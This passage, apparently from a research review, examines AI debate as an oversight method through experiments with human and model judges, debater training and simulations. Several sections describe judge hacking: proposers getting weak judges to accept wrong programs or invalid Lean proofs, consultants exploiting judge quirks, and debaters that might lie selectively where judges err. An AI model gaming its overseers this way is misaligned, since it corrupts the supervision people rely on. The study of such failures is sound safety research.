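The flat line for debaters is also disappointing, though. If stronger debaters made the truth easier to see, judges would beat them more often and the debaters' ratings would fall. They did not fall, even on QuALITY, where Khan and colleagues had found that better debaters helped. With only 20 questions per dataset, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The rise for judges is also hard to interpret, since a more capable judge knows more of the answers before the debate.

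Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a chain of models could supervise a much stronger one, with each model overseeing one slightly more capable than itself. For a gap of 400 Arena points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% with debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% with three other games, such as finding a backdoor hidden in code. Debate's lead means little here because, as the researchers point out, a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimate also extends the fitted lines beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest models in the debate experiment were only 274 points apart.

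### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues asked whether a critic helps a weak judge decide if a stronger model's answer deserves a reward. The proposer solves a problem, and the critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. Each then makes two speeches. The judge sees the problem and the solution throughout, and after the speeches rules on whether the solution is correct. Consultancy follows the same procedure without the critic.

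Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, which come with automatic tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and has to reproduce the final grid exactly. Both sources let the researchers check every verdict against a known result.

The table shows the five pairs of models. "Checking" is the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself instead of only summarising what others said about it.

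| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Checking in consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
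| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy. The researchers consider the lower figure more reliable, so they report the range of gains as 7 to 16 points. They did not rerun the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so those two gains may also depend on the prompt's wording.

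Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. On the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A proposer that defends its solution unopposed makes the judge more willing to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. A critic can give the judge a specific reason to reject it, such as an input on which the program fails. A second independent consultant did not have the same effect on the programming problems, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain there.

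### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

They tested the first condition by comparing how often the critic was right to agree or disagree with how often the judge was right when it saw only the problem and the solution. The critic was more accurate in the three pairs that benefited, slightly less accurate in the gpt-oss pair, and only 0.7 points more accurate in the smaller Qwen pair. In all five pairs, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage alone is not enough for a pair to benefit. The models solved 60 to 74% of the problems and correctly classified 76 to 91% of solutions.

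The evidence for the second condition is how often the judge checked the solution itself. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge nearly always worked through the solution. In the other two, it did so less often after a critic had spoken. For example, the gpt-oss judge checked the solution itself in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but in 31% of its correct debate verdicts. In debate, it seems to have often repeated the critic's objection without checking it.

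Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. They also derived it from those pairs, so a fair test would use it to predict the results for new ones. The puzzle pairs also have much wider capability gaps than the code pairs, which could explain part of the difference.

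It is also unclear whether the judge contributed anything. In every pair that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's, so a developer who used the critic's opinion as the reward, without a judge, would have had about equally good labels. The researchers suspect that judges often just adopt the critic's view. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, although critics probably make their mistakes on harder problems. The high checking rates do not rule out that judges were copying the critic, because they cover only correct verdicts.

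Rebuttals had no measurable effect. On the pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time whether they saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds. For labelling existing answers, one critique can therefore replace a debate with less compute. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would help in training, where a proposer that has to defend its answer might learn to write a better one.

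### Whether this critic is an adversary

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic free to agree is only part of a scaffolded grader (a set of prompts that helps a model mark an answer). Safety debate has to work when one side benefits from the judge's mistakes, but nothing in this experiment gave the critic a reason to mislead anyone. A judge who trusts an honest critic that knows more than it does will do well, but that result is little evidence of how the judge would do with a critic that has learned to win.

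The experiment restored the weak judge but not the opposed rewards, and the researchers accepted that their protocol is cooperative. They chose it because they consider open consultancy the fairest comparison, and they want to train models under both this version and the zero-sum one to see how well each works. The choice also has a practical argument in its favor. The proposers solve 60 to 74% of these problems, so a critic that had to object every time would invent faults in most of the solutions it read. But a judge in a zero-sum debate has to deal with those invented faults.

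The same critic questioned the use of macro-F1, which can favour a judge merely for being less agreeable. Suppose half of all solutions are right and the judge guesses. Its macro-F1 is 0.50 if it accepts half of them and about 0.40 if it accepts 90%, although it is right half the time in both cases. Debate makes judges less agreeable, so some of its lead could be an artefact of the measure. The researchers recalculated their results with Youden's J, a statistic that is zero for any judge who guesses, and the gains remained significant. In plain accuracy, debate led by between 7.6 and 10.9 points on the three pairs. These results answer the statistical objection fairly well, but the objection about incentives remains until someone trains the critic model.

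### People who begin with a false belief

Developers can already reward programs that pass automatic tests. Debate matters more for questions that have no such test, and the judge often has an opinion on those questions before the debate starts. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic airliners. Someone who thinks they never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research rather than an existing market.

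Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half started with the false general belief. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate, and chose again. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five experiments, including those with consultancy and group discussion.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). When a consultant argued for a single statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

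These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of debate. The debate group started below 50%, so people who learned nothing and guessed again would have gained nearly nine points. The consultancy group could not have gained in this way. Two other groups also read debates before a discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain over the three groups is about ten points, which is probably a better estimate than sixteen.

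In another version, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% before the debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, people had revised their general belief and not just learned one fact.

Confidence partly predicted accuracy. Of the people who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate, 75.0% had chosen the true statement. Keeping only those verdicts would discard nearly three quarters of the data, so a developer would pay for many verdicts it didn't use.

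*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* examines beliefs that people held more strongly. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who assessed 121 fact-checked claims. GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite reference sources. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

Debate raised the accuracy of both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%, but raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore large for the mainstream group and not significant for the sceptics. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage of 4 to 10 points.

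Most of the harm from consultancy came from sessions in which the consultant was wrong and the judge had been right. Only 49.3% of judges in those sessions kept the right answer, whereas a debate always includes someone who defends it. Judges also estimated their own reliability better after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate, slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%, and a much worse 0.335 after consultancy.

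The two studies found fairly similar gains, of seven points and roughly ten. In both, the judges could read the whole question but lacked facts that the debaters had learned or looked up. Debate may have helped by supplying those facts, much as the quotations did on QuALITY. Carro and colleagues' judges had no verified quotations, so their improvement is some evidence that people can tell which of two strangers is better informed. It is weaker evidence that people can follow difficult reasoning, because the statements required no long chain of steps. The researchers list this among the study's limits. They also wrote the statements themselves, without checks by domain experts.

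### Models as judges of the same claims

Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debate to model judges. The table compares the results for model judges that received no instructions about what to believe with those for the human judges.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
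| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

GPT-4o's result comes close to the test Valentine proposed, with a judge from the GPT-4 generation and a much newer debater. The judge's accuracy did not improve, but it already answered most questions correctly, so it had little room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. It seems to have been susceptible to persuasion of either kind.

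The most worrying result is for Gemma 3 4B, which answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly without debate but did no better than chance after a debate in which one side argued for the right answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large, and Kenton and colleagues interpret their own results the same way. Human judges don't fit this pattern easily, since the gap was presumably largest for them and they still improved. The researchers did not control the size of the gap, and they call the interpretation tentative.

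To imitate judges who begin with a mistaken belief, they also told models what to believe about each topic. Half received the true general belief and half the false one. Debate raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but left GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 almost unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4 started from the false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Judges were told to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. These results partly measure role-play, since a model that kept its false belief may have given more weight to the first half of that instruction.

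Voting had not significantly improved the accuracy of juries of models, and they did worse when they had to agree. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. The loss came from panels in which two of the three had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Carro and colleagues also tried mixed juries of one person and two models. Discussing the debate with the models did not significantly improve the people's accuracy, which was 54.3% before the discussion and 57.1% after it.

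### Whether a weak model can stand in for a person

Most debate experiments use model judges because people are slow and expensive. The substitution is safe only if models and people respond to debates in similar ways, and so far the evidence that they do is poor.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people reached 70.1% accuracy after debate and an ordinary model judge reached 69.8%. The researchers then tried to make the model judge more like the participants by giving it personas based on human demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19, and its accuracy rose to 78.5%. They take this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced models. But the personas made the model a worse imitation of the participants, because it was now about eight points more accurate than they were.

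In Carro and colleagues' results, people and models differed both in accuracy and in how debate affected them. Debate helped people but left most models unchanged or made them worse. Prior knowledge probably accounts for much of the difference, because the facts were likely in the models' training data, whereas people had to learn them from the debate. A model that already knows the answer can't show how someone who doesn't know it would respond. Debate helped both people and models on QuALITY, where neither could know the answer beforehand, though Khan and colleagues' human judges were still more accurate than the models.

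Models and people also have different weaknesses as judges. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges' bias towards one answer position was stronger in debates than in direct answering. They suspect that both Gemini judges underrated GPT-3.5 because models tend to prefer text from their own family. Elasky and colleagues found that their weaker judges stopped checking solutions when a critic spoke. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

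Average accuracy is weak evidence of whether models judge debates as people do. Two judges who each get 70 of 100 questions right may share all 30 of their mistakes or none. A better test would give the same debates to people and models and compare their verdicts on each question. It would also need debates in which one side tries to exploit the judge, since a model might agree with people about ordinary arguments but fall for tricks that people would notice.

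The mismatch between model and human judges matters if a developer trains debaters with a model judge and later shows their debates to people. The debaters will have practised persuading the model, and people may be harder or easier to mislead. If the model remains the judge, it needs to be accurate even when debaters are rewarded for exploiting its mistakes, but it doesn't need to resemble a human judge.

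## Early debate training and simulated training

Most debaters in the experiments so far had never been rewarded for winning. Experiments with these debaters show how judges handle the arguments that existing models tend to write, but the safety claim is about what models will write after a developer has rewarded them for winning thousands of debates.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy from a check during use that catches false or harmful outputs. Experiments with prompted debaters are mostly relevant to the check. Their results could understate or overstate how well debate would work in training, because rewards might teach debaters to find better evidence or to find phrases that sway the judge regardless of the truth.

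According to an early progress report from NYU's Alignment Research Group, if the theory is right, a model trained to win debates should avoid claims its opponent could expose, while a model trained as a consultant should make plausible false claims more freely.

### Training the debaters and the judge together

Radhakrishnan described the first training of this kind in a 2023 update from Anthropic. The debaters and the judge were versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 model. The questions came from QuALITY, and the judge could not see the story. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing the other's. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

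One model wrote the speeches for both answers, A and B. The judge gave each answer a logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The reward for A's speech was the judge's logit for A minus its logit for B, and the reward for B's speech was the negative of that. If the judge gave A a probability of 80%, the rewards were about 1.39 and −1.39, since the natural logarithm of 80/20 is about 1.39. Radhakrishnan at first added a score from a model trained to predict human preferences, but later runs gave similar results without it.

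The judge was trained at the same time to predict the correct answer from the question and the two speeches. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the speeches, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had improved at using the speeches rather than at guessing from the question alone.

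The debaters also improved, with later versions beating earlier ones. But for any one version of the judge, stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. The 4.6-point gain comes from comparing versions of the judge across the same collection of debaters, so it is mainly evidence about training judges, not debaters. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show the expected link between debater strength and judge accuracy.

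The judge's training also required known answers, which a supervisor lacks for the questions debate is meant for. Radhakrishnan proposed a harder test, in which a developer would train the judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train the debaters on a new task. If the verdicts became more accurate, the judge would have learned something general about assessing arguments.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

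Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed while training the debaters, again on QuALITY. They first had to correct the judge's bias toward consultants. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with untrained consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. A judge this trusting makes consultancy look worse than it has to be. Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' consultancies had believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

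Arnesen and colleagues at NYU had tried smaller open models as judges and found them too error-prone. They instead fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies, using the human judges' verdicts. The resulting judge was calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a probability of 80%, the answer was right about 80% of the time. It was also a much more capable model than the debaters, which were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and was weaker only because it could not see the story.

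The debaters first learned to imitate transcripts from people and from GPT-4-Turbo. They were then trained with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of its own outputs by making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. To produce the pairs, the model debated itself for two turns. One side wrote two alternative opening speeches and two alternative follow-ups to each, which gave four versions of the debate. At the end of each version, the judge assigned a probability to that side's answer. The reward r for a follow-up speech was this probability, and the reward for an opening speech was the average probability over the two versions that contained it.

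Suppose opening speech X leads to final probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and speech Y to 0.7 and 0.5. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.6. Ordinary DPO would record only that X beat Y. Arnesen and colleagues converted the rewards into a target for how strongly the model should prefer X:

P(X ≻ Y) = σ(γ·r(X) − γ·r(Y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

With γ = 7, the value they used for debate, the target here is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. If the rewards had been 0.61 and 0.60, the target would have been about 0.52, so a trivial difference would hardly have affected the model. The model's own preference depends on how far training has changed its probabilities:

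P_θ(X ≻ Y) = σ(β·[log(π_θ(X)/π_ref(X)) − log(π_θ(Y)/π_ref(Y))])

Here π_θ(X) is the probability that the model now gives to speech X at that point in the debate, π_ref(X) is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β is 0.5. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two preferences:

L = −P·log P_θ − (1 − P)·log(1 − P_θ)

A small extra term, with a weight of 0.005, encourages the model to make the better speech more likely. Without that term, the loss is lowest when P_θ equals P. In the example, this happens when the ratio of X's probability to Y's is about 16 times its starting value. Ordinary DPO has no such minimum and would keep increasing the ratio.

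### What the trained debaters learned

The debater's win rate against other saved versions of itself rose from 31% before self-play to 67% when fully trained. Over the same training, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in debates where each version faced a copy of itself (p < 10⁻⁶). Nobody had previously shown a significant gain in judge accuracy from training debaters, and the debaters' rewards did not use the correct answers. The trend also held on harder questions. Arnesen and colleagues identified these by asking the debater, before self-play, which side it would rather defend, and it picked the wrong answer on about a third of them.

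The trained consultants also became more convincing. The judge accepted their assigned answer 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but it became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Consultancy differs from debate in several ways, so the researchers added two intermediate conditions. Both used the same trained consultants, who never saw an opponent's speech.

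| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose scores are averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who reply to each other | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. The other two come from some mixture of training against an opponent and replying to one. The replies probably contributed little, since judges in a separate run with only one speech per side were just as accurate as in two-turn debates. Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues had also found no benefit from later speeches with prompted models, but one could have hoped that training would make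 rebuttals useful.

The changes in the speeches are stronger evidence that training against an opponent helps. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before self-play. The consultant used about 70% fewer quotations, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. The debaters' win rates under GPT-4o and the trained GPT-4-Turbo judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned to exploit quirks of the judge used in their training, while the debaters had learned to argue in ways that worked more widely. However, both judges come from the same developer, so a trick that works on one may well work on the other.

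When each side gave only one speech, more skilled consultants also led to more accurate verdicts. An earlier report from NYU's Alignment Research Group, which covered one-speech debates among 16 debaters of varying skill, likewise found that judge accuracy rose with skill in debate and in ensembled and double consultancy. Rising accuracy therefore does not by itself prove that opposed rewards are working. The training was also mild, with two rounds of updates and a penalty for drifting from the original model, and a longer run might have exposed weaknesses in the judge that this one did not.

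### What assigned sides leave untested

Radhakrishnan assigned each debater an answer to defend, as did Arnesen and colleagues. Half of the speeches therefore argued for a wrong answer, and training rewarded those speeches whenever the judge believed them. This is a reasonable way to evaluate a judge, but it cannot show whether a debater would choose to defend the correct answer.

The judge's accuracy can be used to estimate the incentive debaters would have if they could choose their sides. If the judge sides with the right answer in 77% of debates between equally skilled debaters, a debater that always defends the right answer wins 77% of the time against an equal opponent who takes the other side, which favours honesty on average. But the judge's errors may be concentrated on certain questions, where the wrong answer wins. A debater that learned to recognise those questions would do better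 by lying on them and being honest elsewhere. Experiments with assigned sides don't show how well a trained debater could learn to do this.

Carro and colleagues studied a related incentive in their 2025 paper *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their opinion on each question five times and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer after a rewording. The models then debated both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand.

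The researchers read this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is right, a debater has a reason to argue for what it believes. A simpler possible explanation is that debaters won with their own beliefs because the judge already held them. For a given question, the judge chose the same side in about 84.5% of simultaneous debates, regardless of who was arguing, which suggests that it often followed its own opinion, and language models tend to share opinions. When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. This is evidence against the idea that models argue worse for positions they don't believe.

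These models often switched to the side that suited the judge described to them, and facing an opponent did not consistently discourage this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The judge in the sessions did not play the described character, so the experiment doesn't show whether switching would have helped the models persuade such a judge. The experiment also didn't involve any training. The paper notes that lying takes people less effort with practice. Training with assigned sides gives a model a lot of practice at defending what it does not believe.

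### Simulating training with a tree of arguments

A training run is expensive, and when it fails, the cause may be the game or the training settings. In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment proposed testing the game first, using best-of-N to simulate the effect of training on each player. They generated real replies for both players, where Khan and colleagues had used placeholders, so they could strengthen one player without changing the other. They also measured the proposer's accuracy on problems where it writes its own solution.

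For each problem, the debater model writes 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of every solution. The critic's instructions forbid it to concede. A weaker model reads the problem, a solution and a critique, then answers "yes" or "no" when asked if the solution is correct. The proposer's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In a longer version, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to every critique. This version takes more than 50,000 calls to the debater model per problem, which costs about $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

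Once this tree exists, the effect of any amount of selection follows from arithmetic. Rank the N solutions from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N). If the proposer draws n solutions with replacement and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps the one with rank i is

(i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above i, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and about 18% with ten. The same formula applies to the critic with the ranking reversed, because lower scores are better for the critic.

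The calculation first finds each solution's expected score against the critic, then ranks the solutions by that score and applies the formula to the proposer. The following made-up tree has one correct and one wrong program, with two critiques of each.

| Program | Judge's score without a critique | Score after each critique | Average over critiques | Expected score with a best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
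| Correct | 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.70 and 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A proposer that draws one program is right half the time. Best-of-2 selects the higher-scoring program 75% of the time. Without a critic, the wrong program scores higher, so best-of-2 lowers the proposer's accuracy to 25% while raising the average score from 0.70 to 0.75, an effect called judge hacking. With a critic, the correct program scores higher, so best-of-2 raises accuracy to 75%.

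Optimising the critic leaves accuracy at 75% here. A best-of-2 critic finds the more damaging critique three times in four, which lowers both programs' scores but keeps the correct program ahead. Accuracy changes only if optimisation reverses which program scores higher. If the two critiques left the wrong program with scores of 0.90 and 0.30, its average would be 0.60, higher than the correct program's. The best-of-2 critic would lower that average to 0.45, below the correct program's 0.525, and accuracy would rise from 25% to 75%.

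### What the simulation found

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as debater and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. The problems came from three benchmarks whose solutions can be checked automatically: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles), and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean).

On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed both effects. On ARC-AGI-1, selection against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, so this much selection pressure does not always lead to hacking of a weak judge. A critic also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs, as it did on the programming problems.

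Optimising the critic made no detectable difference to proposer accuracy on any of the three tasks; critiques from a prompted model were enough. Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, even as the proposers' win rate rose. Proposers seem to have persuaded the judge to accept invalid proofs. Optimising the rebuttals also had no clear benefit.

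The extra rounds give the judge more text and use more computation, so the researchers compared debate with a proposer that could use a similar number of tokens to think before it answered. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but worse on the Lean proofs.

These results all come from 28 problems (ten from LiveCodeBench) that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in 5% to 60% of attempts. The patterns were similar on a second set of 30 problems, chosen more randomly, and in a version of the programming experiment in which the judge could reason before answering.

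### Why a better critic might have gone unnoticed

Arcadia Alignment's researchers leave open the possibility that critic optimisation helps, and they give three reasons why their method could miss a small benefit. If the proposer chooses between only a few solutions, even a perfect critic can't raise accuracy much. If the critic chooses between only a few critiques, it can rarely change the order of the solutions. If it chooses between many, the result depends on a handful of extreme critiques out of 50 and becomes too noisy to measure. The problems may also have been too easy, since a prompted critic already brought accuracy close to its ceiling on some of them.

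Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, because they were better at working out an input that makes the program fail. On another problem, selecting the most persuasive critiques reduced accuracy, because none of the critiques contained a working counterexample.

In one of the published successes, the task was to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. For the simplest branching case, a centre with two outer points, the proposer's formula gives 6. A weak critic also calculated 6 and found no error in this case, and the judge left the program with a score of 0.59. A strong critic calculated 4, called this a definitive counterexample, and reduced the score to zero.

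The right figure is 5. The first move always reaches a new point, and after that each attempt to reach the other point takes two moves and succeeds half the time, which adds four moves on average. The strong critic was right that the formula was wrong, but its own calculation was also wrong. The judge gave full credit to a counterexample that contained a false number. In training, that reward would have encouraged the critic to produce confident arithmetic, which would work just as well against a correct program. We can't tell from one case how common this is, but Elasky and colleagues suspected that their weaker judges also failed to check the critic.

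A follow-up analysis, posted as a comment on the results, separated two benefits of sampling many critiques. Averaging over the critiques makes each solution's score less noisy, and searching through them can find the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, but searching had almost none except on the programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the apparent benefit of an adversary may therefore have come from asking the judge the same question many times with different prompts.

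### Where best-of-N departs from training

Best-of-N treats each problem separately, whereas reinforcement learning carries over what worked on earlier problems, so it can find a phrase or format that impresses the judge on every problem. The Arcadia researchers acknowledge this gap in their method. To save money, they also gave the debaters no private reasoning, which handicapped the critics. A critic would often raise two or three supposed flaws and withdraw them while writing before it reached a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

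The researchers consider a positive result in the simulation necessary, though not sufficient, for training to work. It is clearly not sufficient, but it is doubtful that it is necessary for critics. On the programming problem where none of the critiques contained a valid counterexample, selecting among them could not have helped, but a critic rewarded over thousands of problems might learn to calculate a valid counterexample. A null result for critic optimisation is therefore weaker evidence against debate training than a case of judge hacking is against a judge.

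### The pixel game with adjustable players

Another 2026 experiment reused the image game from the original debate proposal and varied how hard the players optimise. Each image has 36 cells, and the judge, a small image classifier, sees only four of them. In consultancy, one player, the proposer, names a class, such as the digit 7, and picks the four cells that best support it. In debate, an opponent picks two of the four and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the named class. Proposer accuracy is how often the named class is correct.

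The players are quantilizers, which rank their options and choose at random among the top k. When k is 1, a player always takes the best option, and as k grows, it plays more randomly. When the choice of cells is fully random, the player names the class that the judge rates most likely on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. This amounts to an ensemble of the judge's own guesses, without selected evidence.

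The table gives proposer accuracy for a judge trained on random cells and then frozen. In the "whitened" images, the experimenters removed the average differences between classes. The debate figures are for the version in which players take turns choosing one cell.

| Images | Ensemble of the judge | Consultancy, full optimisation | Debate, full optimisation | Classifier that sees the whole image |
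|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Consultancy became less accurate on all six sets as the consultant optimised harder. With tens of thousands of combinations to search, a consultant can usually find four cells that make the judge confident in a wrong class. An opponent who controls two of the cells makes such combinations hard to reach, so accuracy in debate stayed roughly flat. But even at the best setting for equally strong players, debate's lead over the ensemble was only under three points on every set, and debate was much less accurate than a classifier that could see the whole image.

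Making the opponent stronger than the first player usually raised proposer accuracy (how often the named class was correct) slightly but lowered judge accuracy, because the judge had more misleading cells to read. Measuring only judge accuracy would therefore have made the stronger opponent seem harmful.

The experimenters also trained judges on the cells that the players chose. When these judges could see the named class, consultancy reached 94.4% on the digits and no version of debate exceeded 94.1%. Debate's advantage over consultancy had depended on a judge that could not adapt. The experimenters concluded that the opponent mainly keeps the first player away from the rare evidence that fools the judge, and that debate did not give the judge the extra power that the complexity theory describes.

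The result may depend a good deal on the use of images. Four random cells from a picture of a digit are often informative, so averaging over them works well, but random lines from a book would seldom answer a question about it. The players also exchanged no arguments, so they could not do any of the judge's reasoning for it. Finally, a developer can retrain a small classifier on every new trick, but can retrain human judges only to a limited extent. With human judges, an opponent that keeps a fixed judge from being exploited would still be useful, even if it taught the judge nothing.

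## Reinforcement learning against a fixed weak judge

In 2026, two teams trained debaters by reinforcement learning, one in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the other, Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind. In both experiments, the proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic responds, and a weaker model with fixed weights judges whether the solution is correct. The proposer chooses its own answer, so it is never assigned a false one to defend. One model plays both proposer and critic and learns from both sets of rewards. The game is much simpler than the prover–estimator protocol, under which Guan and Hou's models had learned very little.

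The experimenters used the known correct answers only to measure progress, not to calculate the debate rewards. Each team compared debate with two other ways of training the proposer. One was open consultancy, which is also the ordinary form of RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The other was RLVR (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards), in which an automatic check compares the final answer with the known one. RLVR results serve as an upper reference for the comparison.

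Proposer accuracy matters most here, because Kenton and colleagues, like the 2018 proposal, would keep only the proposer's first answer after training.

### Better solutions and worse verdicts

The MATS team used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, for both debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of school competition problems. In the shorter debate, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the longer one, the proposer then answered and the critic replied again. Each training step covered 64 problems with eight debates on each, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

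Proposer accuracy on problems outside the training set rose in every run. With the Llama judge, accuracy under both versions of debate was between that of consultancy and RLVR, as the team had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could already distinguish nearly all correct solutions from incorrect ones at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

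In the longer debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's verdicts shifted in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

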